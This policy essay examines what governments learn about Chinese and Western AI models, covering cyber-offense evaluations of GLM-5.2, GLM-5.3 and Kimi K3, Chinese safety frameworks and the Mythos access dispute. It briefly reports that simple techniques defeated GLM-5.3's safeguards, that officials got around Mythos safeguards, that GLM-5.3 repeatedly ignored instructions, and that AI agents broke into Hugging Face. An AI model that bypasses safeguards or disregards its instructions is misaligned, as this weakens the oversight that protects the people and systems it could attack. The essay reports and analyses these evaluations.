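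CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a government that tested it only in English would have missed the censorship. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, gives a fuller picture. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from the previous December. These are some of its scores, in percent, beside those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models:

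| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building working attack code | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solving security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
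| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones in science and mathematics but were well behind in cybersecurity and on PortBench. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that involved building attack code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took control of it when it worked as an agent, a clear improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 results.

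Britain's AISI has tested the same models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

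The British and American governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted version.

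Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of the remaining gap. When the company announced it on 14 August, it said it would release the weights two weeks later, after more safety work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. The assessment, its latest of a Chinese model, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

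Japan's AI safety institute followed with its own evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight of the 41 tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Four weeks earlier, the institute had concluded that advanced abilities of this kind had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

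Private testers reached broadly similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. It also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

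### How far can anyone trust these tests?

The American evaluations are open to an obvious political objection. According to NIST, when CAISI released its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they made clear that "American AI dominates". A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the centre would have published a result that embarrassed him.

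Doubts about the centre's independence have grown in the United States too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this could lead it to alter or soften its findings. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. By then it had also stopped publishing its research. NIST's early December list of the centre's publications includes new guidance, but no evaluation of a Chinese model after GLM-5.3 and no similar report devoted to an American model since the 2025 change of name. Chinese developers have therefore had more public scrutiny from the centre than American ones.

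Anyone can download the weights and check CAISI's results, which is the best answer to doubts about its impartiality. CAISI and the British institute both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, although Britain's longer attack simulations suggested a wider gap. CAISI also gave GLM-5.3 a higher ExploitBench score than Z.ai did, about 9.8 out of 16 compared with about 8.7. A centre trying to belittle Chinese models would be very unlikely to report that result. However, a high hacking score can also be politically useful, because it makes a foreign model look dangerous.

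Honest testers can still misjudge a model. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, below its predecessor, and a government that stopped there would have concluded that the model was nearly harmless. But the testers found from the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work to the scoring tool. They changed three settings for how the software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. They could not tell which setting mattered because they changed all three together.

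Other testers have taken some precautions against such mistakes. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks before relying on its own GLM-5.2 results, to rule out a faulty setup. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its methods to each one. Even the three ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 are not quite comparable, since CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese institute allowed only one, according to 日本時事新聞.

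Z.ai and CAISI disagree about GLM-5.2's coding ability. Z.ai placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. Z.ai cannot inspect the tasks, so it cannot show that they are unfair. CAISI has a good reason to keep them secret, because public questions can leak into training data. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench. The difference could be due to leaked SWE-Bench questions or to PortBench being a harder test. A benchmark held by an institution that both sides trusted could settle the matter, but no such institution exists.

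The comparison of safeguards is more contentious, because testers who download a Chinese model examine it without the protections on the developer's own service. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service and warns that doing so might give different results, especially on safety. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is sure to stay with the model when someone else runs it.

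Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the exact figures need confirmation. The overall finding is more credible because CAISI and the British institute also found that safeguards did little to stop open-weight models from attempting attacks. The downloaded version is the right one to test for a government worried about criminals, but the results are less informative for a company deciding whether to use Z.ai's own service.

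Weak safeguards also have some benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, GLM-5.2 helped with the defence after an American model had refused, according to Kristy Loke in Graylin and colleagues. Tests that count every refusal as a success would not measure this benefit. Some Chinese developers also blame American export controls for weak safety work, because a laboratory short of computing power has less for testing. That argument is plausible for large test programmes, but writing and publishing a safety policy takes hardly any computing power.

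These scores do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The Japanese tests used known flaws in one part of a web browser, without the browser's other protections. The simulated network in the British and American tests had no active defenders.

### What Chinese institutes publish

Chinese institutes can show foreign governments which risks Chinese experts worry about and how they measure them, information that a downloaded model does not provide. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework for managing severe risks and an analysis of how various Chinese and foreign models performed against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the findings showed a closer match with British and American work in both the risks studied and the methods (AI Frontiers). The *AI Frontiers* article, by Carnegie researchers, called this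 a significant step but judged Chinese risk evaluation far less developed than its American and British equivalents.

Chinese institutions have since begun to specialise. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, describes the Shanghai laboratory as building the technical tools for evaluation. Its platform OpenCompass covers hundreds of benchmarks, and in July 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing abilities, safety and the behaviour of agents throughout a model's life. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing focuses more on which risks to test for. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers subjects such as autonomous agents, robots and catastrophic risk.

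Foreign testers can borrow the methods in these publications or compare scores. The publications probably reveal little about models that outsiders cannot already test. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

Language is a smaller obstacle. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report on AI safety in November 2025, and English readers can follow it through a translation in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A government with Chinese-speaking analysts could read such reports without waiting for a translation.

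The industry ministry began work on a new safety benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry leads, was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex needs and that industry required a standard testing platform. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories and to assess generative AI on six dimensions:

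- content safety
- value alignment
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The centre will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and its targets include false answers, data leaks and attempts to get around safeguards. None of the six headings refers to cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although some of the 31 risks might. The notice that Chen describes does not commit the centre to publishing results. If it does publish them, foreign governments may learn how well Chinese models follow Chinese rules, but not necessarily how dangerous the models are.

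### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than about performance. None of the five on METR's list or in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index appears to have published a safety framework, and safety test results are also scarce. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI noted that the company had reported no results of its own for cyber abilities, resistance to attacks on agents, or safeguards.

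Z.ai changed this in part with GLM-5.3. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, explains how the company ran ExploitBench. Z.ai allowed the model up to 300 exchanges on each of the 41 tasks, combined the results of three rounds, and restricted internet access to prevent the agent from cheating. A foreign tester can repeat that procedure, and the Japanese institute's figure was close to Z.ai's. The company also gave a safety reason for holding back the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving such a reason.

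Z.ai's announcement gave foreign governments two weeks' warning that a powerful open-weight model was coming. That is more specific than anything they have learned from the declarations China has signed at summits. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and Z.ai had a commercial reason to advertise the model's skill at finding security flaws.

Stock exchange disclosures are another source of information. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and planned a second listing in Shanghai. CAISI's report could therefore include the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million, which had doubled every year since 2022. Published accounts may also help outsiders estimate what a developer spends on computing, but unlisted companies do not have to publish them for investors.

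### What companies file with Chinese regulators

The Chinese government receives far more information about AI developed in China than other governments do. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, specified that for this assessment companies should check their training data, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of sampled answers were acceptable.

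TC260's document listed 31 risks in five groups, as does the industry ministry's planned benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark builds on the filing rules. The groups range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringement of people's rights. Most of these risks have little to do with the dangers that the British and American institutes test for. In July 2026, contacts close to regulators told Graylin and colleagues that official attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse was fairly limited.

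The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services that have completed registration, but not their assessments. Foreign governments can learn that a Chinese service has passed, but not what it scored or which questions it failed. China has no known agreement to share the filings with other governments. Western governments do not routinely share their developers' confidential files with China either.

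China could publish average scores for each type of risk, without naming companies, through the UN's Global Dialogue or WAICO. Because the tests deal so much with political content, foreign safety institutes might find only a few of the 31 categories useful. They probably lose less by not seeing the filings than the volume of paperwork suggests.

### What stays out of sight

Five subjects remain largely hidden, and the multilateral channels that China has joined would do little to reveal them.

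| Subject | What outsiders can learn now | Would a multilateral channel that China has joined reveal more? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Whatever the developer announces | No. The scientific reports rely on existing research |
| Internal use of models | Almost nothing | No. No channel asks for it |
| Serious incidents | Cases that become public | Not at first. The UN panel can analyse a case after it becomes public |
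| Computing resources | Outside estimates, company accounts | Only slightly. The UN panel repeats existing estimates |
| Military work | Official statements, research papers, foreign intelligence | No. The UN panel's remit excludes it |

Unreleased models matter more as developers get closer to the frontier, and they could become harder to obtain if Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access that it was reportedly considering in July 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, leaders of Chinese laboratories said they were under no pressure to close their models. The leaders may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or the limits may have stopped short of ending open weights altogether. If Beijing stopped the release of China's best models, CAISI and its foreign counterparts would lose their main source of information, which China's membership of the UN bodies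 would not replace.

The Chinese government may also have only a partial view of how developers use models internally. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer does not have to register a new model as a public service if it uses the model only to write its own code or run experiments. Internal use could also cause serious incidents long before a model is released, and the planned channel for incidents links only China and the United States.

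Outsiders struggle to measure Chinese developers' computing resources, partly because Chinese companies rent capacity abroad. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia-class chips, which they access through offshore partners. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia, while Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. If the UN panel's estimate of China's share of computing power counts machines by location, it omits the capacity Chinese developers rent abroad. The host countries could supply some of the missing data without China's help, though data centre operators might object to naming their customers.

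Military AI work will probably stay hidden longest, since the United States would be equally unwilling to disclose its own. Tests of civilian models give a rough indication of what Chinese forces could use, because anyone, including an army, can download GLM-5.3. The tests cannot show whether Chinese forces have downloaded it, what they have added to it, or how much their officers rely on its answers.

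## What does China learn about AI developed elsewhere?

China learns a lot about how foreign companies and governments manage AI risk, because they publish much of this information and Chinese researchers read it closely. It learns much less about the strongest American models, whose developers neither release the weights nor offer the models in China. In 2026 this gap became a diplomatic issue over one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos.

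### What anyone in China can read

The most useful public documents are probably foreign developers' safety frameworks, which Chinese developers can study for free. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks cover cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies disagree about where to set thresholds, how often to test, and whether their last resort should be to pause development or delete a model's weights.

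Language is not much of a barrier. METR wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, put it in the public domain and published it in Chinese, English and French. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments therefore had a template available in Chinese.

Chinese readers also have access to the institute network's guidance and to Inspect, the British testing software, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used. Policy researchers follow foreign documents closely. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised that report for Fudan University in the month it came out. Analysts at CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, have discussed the executive order and presidential memorandum on AI security that the Trump administration issued in June 2026.

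### A Chinese framework and its foreign sources

Citations are firmer evidence that Chinese institutions use this material. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models and a companion to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. The guide cites about 80 sources, most of them foreign, including work by the British institute, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

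The guide makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to any threshold, so it is not the company framework that Z.ai promised at Seoul. It is still probably the closest thing to one that a Chinese signatory has published. Several of its main ideas came from abroad, and Chinese researchers altered them.

The "yellow line" is a warning level that a model reaches before the red line of unacceptable danger. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which sets out the thinking behind the Shanghai laboratory's safety work, introduced the yellow line to "complement and extend" schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. A model needs only basic tests until it crosses the yellow line, after which it needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote its policy for itself, whereas the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI offered their framework as an example for all developers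 of general-purpose models.

Some of the tests behind these lines are also foreign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of the laboratory's biological red line, which concerns making harmful agents easier to obtain. The framework prescribes two American benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, to measure how close a model is to that line. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory reported that no model it tested had crossed a red line, but that most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory has since developed more tests of its own, including 17 difficult cyberattack scenarios introduced in its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

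Tse and colleagues also changed how developers should apply danger thresholds to open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can tolerate a fairly dangerous ability because it can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it gives up those controls if it publishes the weights. The guide therefore treats an open-weight model as crossing the same threshold at a lower level of ability, measured by what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after retraining it. It also accounts for how well society could withstand the harm. The adaptation is sensible, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer had followed it, because the decision rests on a "holistic judgment" with no fixed number.

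Marginal risk, an idea from earlier research on open models, is the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing a model needs. A model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well behind them would get a lighter check. Chinese open-weight models have usually trailed closed American ones by several months, so this rule might often spare them the heaviest requirements. It also makes Chinese developers depend on foreign information, since Z.ai cannot judge how far behind it is without reliable results for models it may not be able to use.

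Drawing on American and British research, Tse and colleagues describe removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable defences available. An attacker can often undo safety training with a little extra training, but finds it much harder to teach the model something it never learned. The guide uses GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, but does not disclose whether Z.ai filtered that model's training data in this way.

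Chinese technical papers also closely resemble foreign work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* pairs several with Western counterparts, such as a Chinese deception benchmark with research by the British group Apollo. These similarities do not prove who influenced whom, and researchers with the same kind of models may run into the same problems. But some of the exchange is direct. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Concordia AI among its authors' institutions, alongside Oxford, MIT and Stanford.

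### Did foreign contact change Chinese thinking?

Singer and colleagues argue more broadly that ideas about catastrophic risk spread into Chinese policy through contact with foreigners, without any formal institution. They cite the international statements that Chinese scientists signed in 2023 and the Bletchley summit. In their view, such contact made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though still less important than economic growth.

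A competing explanation is that the concern arose within China. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on principles that included keeping AI controllable. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought official views had changed largely because the technology had changed, and partly because groups within China had raised the issue with the leadership.

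Chinese official media also emphasise the domestic origins of China's AI governance. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, says that the government drafted the national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 with Chinese research organisations and companies. It links the previous version to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

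A Chinese ministry had published a concern about human control two years before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have created it. Foreign contact better explains the form the concern took later, since China's safety institute, its capability thresholds and its use of tests for biological misuse all followed foreign examples. Singer and colleagues accept that domestic developments also mattered. Both accounts are biased, since a state newspaper has reason to present policy as home-grown, and Carnegie, which hosts unofficial dialogues, has some reason to believe that they work.

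Shared vocabulary can also make the two sides seem closer than they are. The China Media Project (2025) warned that Chinese and Western understandings of safe AI differ fundamentally, and many of China's mandatory tests concern political content. But the overlap has since grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a September 2026 headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

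### What China does not receive

China is not known to receive results from the tests that the British and American institutes run before a model's release, beyond what the institute or the developer later publishes. It also cannot access restricted test sets, such as CAISI's PortBench. A Chinese institute can copy the general idea of such a benchmark but cannot compare its scores with CAISI's.

Chinese-controlled companies seem to have kept using Anthropic's products after Anthropic blocked them on national security grounds in 2025, according to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach its model Claude, and Alibaba had not responded when the story was published.

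American officials have also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling American models, which means training it on those models' answers. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* shows that China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. If the accusations are true, some Chinese companies know a good deal about how closed American models behave. But a company that learned this covertly would be unlikely to share it with China's safety researchers.

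### The Mythos case

Anthropic limited its April 2026 preview of Mythos to a small group because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* reported that the group consisted of 40 American and British institutions. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* explained that Anthropic could not publish many details because most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched or undisclosed.

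That month, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic staff for access at an unofficial meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore. Anthropic refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relayed a New York Times report that the request alarmed White House security officials, and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The officials were inferring Beijing's approval and may be right, but a researcher could have asked without instructions.

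In June the restrictions extended far beyond China. Days after Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government told it to suspend access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026).

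Two weeks later, the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026). According to the report, the government was strict because it feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might misuse the model. By early July the government had lifted the restriction on foreigners.

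Friendly governments had been cut off too. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would keep its access to frontier AI, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research. Singapore belongs to the institute network, so membership would not have protected China's access either.

According to the Bloomberg story, Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and they asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this private anxiety with Beijing's public promotion of cheap, open AI.

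Both complaints have some force. An institution with access to Mythos can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers exploit them, while a Chinese bank with the same software has to wait for someone else to issue the repair. Chinese experts could read Mythos Preview's score on the ExploitBench hacking test, but they could not run the model on their own systems. But attackers could use the same ability to find flaws, and Anthropic would have had no reliable way to confirm that a Chinese user's purposes were normal.

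### How Mythos affected the case for talks

Geopolitechs suggested in May that Mythos had given Washington new reasons to talk to Beijing. If the United States reviewed such models before release, its developers would slow down and Chinese developers would catch up, unless China did something similar. If the United States kept such models from criminals and terrorists, those groups might get an equivalent from China a few months later. The two governments might also want limits on using such models against each other's power grids or hospitals.

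Public statements fit this account. A US Treasury official announced on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit and mentioned threats from non-state actors. The Chinese think tank essay that cited the International AI Safety Report in May also pointed to Mythos as an example of a global problem. This evidence is circumstantial, and Geopolitechs acknowledged working from fragments of information.

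Mythos may have made talks more attractive but also made it harder to share anything in them. Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs they feared that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese developers. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's weights or training data unacceptable. American experts suspect China of the same. One told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that Beijing had used the earlier talks mainly "to gather information about the United States".

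In late August, the state-linked commentary account Yuyuan Tantian demanded that the United States prove its own companies followed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any substantive discussion at the coming talks, the Deccan Chronicle reported. It also accused Claude of covertly monitoring users. The demand for equal rules is reasonable, but China would find it awkward to apply to itself, since its leading developers publish fewer safety documents than Anthropic does. The talks went ahead in September without any public sign that Washington had met the demand.

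### Does openness favour China?

Some people argue that openness mostly benefits China, because Western companies and institutes publish more. Others reply that Chinese developers reveal more by giving away the models themselves.

| Information | What China learns about American and British AI | What others learn about Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published by most leading American developers | General guides, but none from a leading developer about itself |
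| Test methods | Extensive guidance and software | Some, mostly from state-backed laboratories |
| The best released models | Published scores; use is restricted | Full weights for many of them |
| Training data | Very little | Very little |
| Tests before release | Only what developers or institutes publish | Only what developers publish |

A column in Jewish World Review cited a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model release in the past year. Chinese researchers have also clearly used foreign methods, but this does not necessarily harm other countries. If Z.ai adopted a British technique that made its models worse at helping people build weapons, everyone within reach of those weapons would benefit.

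The counterclaim is stronger on what models can do. Tech Policy Press observed that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China apparently shares its best. That is slightly exaggerated, since Meta and Google have released open-weight models, though these were not the strongest American models of their time. Access to weights also allows more thorough testing. Sending questions to a model reveals only the minimum harm it might do, while someone with the weights can remove its safeguards and measure how much more harmful it becomes. Foreign governments can test GLM-5.3 this way, but Chinese institutes lack the weights to do the same with Mythos.

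A government can learn more about what a rival's released models can do today from their weights than from a safety framework, although the weights reveal little about unreleased models. Foreign documents such as safety frameworks may be more useful than weights to a government setting up its own testing institute.

The balance could shift quickly if Beijing restricted open-weight releases. ChinaTechNews' *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting access to the country's best models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had already warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that continued state support for open weights was not guaranteed. Yet Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July to encourage open source, according to The Wire China (2026). Concordia AI also concluded that the AI export controls China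 introduced in the autumn did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Even under a complete ban, foreign testers would keep the models they already have, though these would become less informative as China developed new ones.
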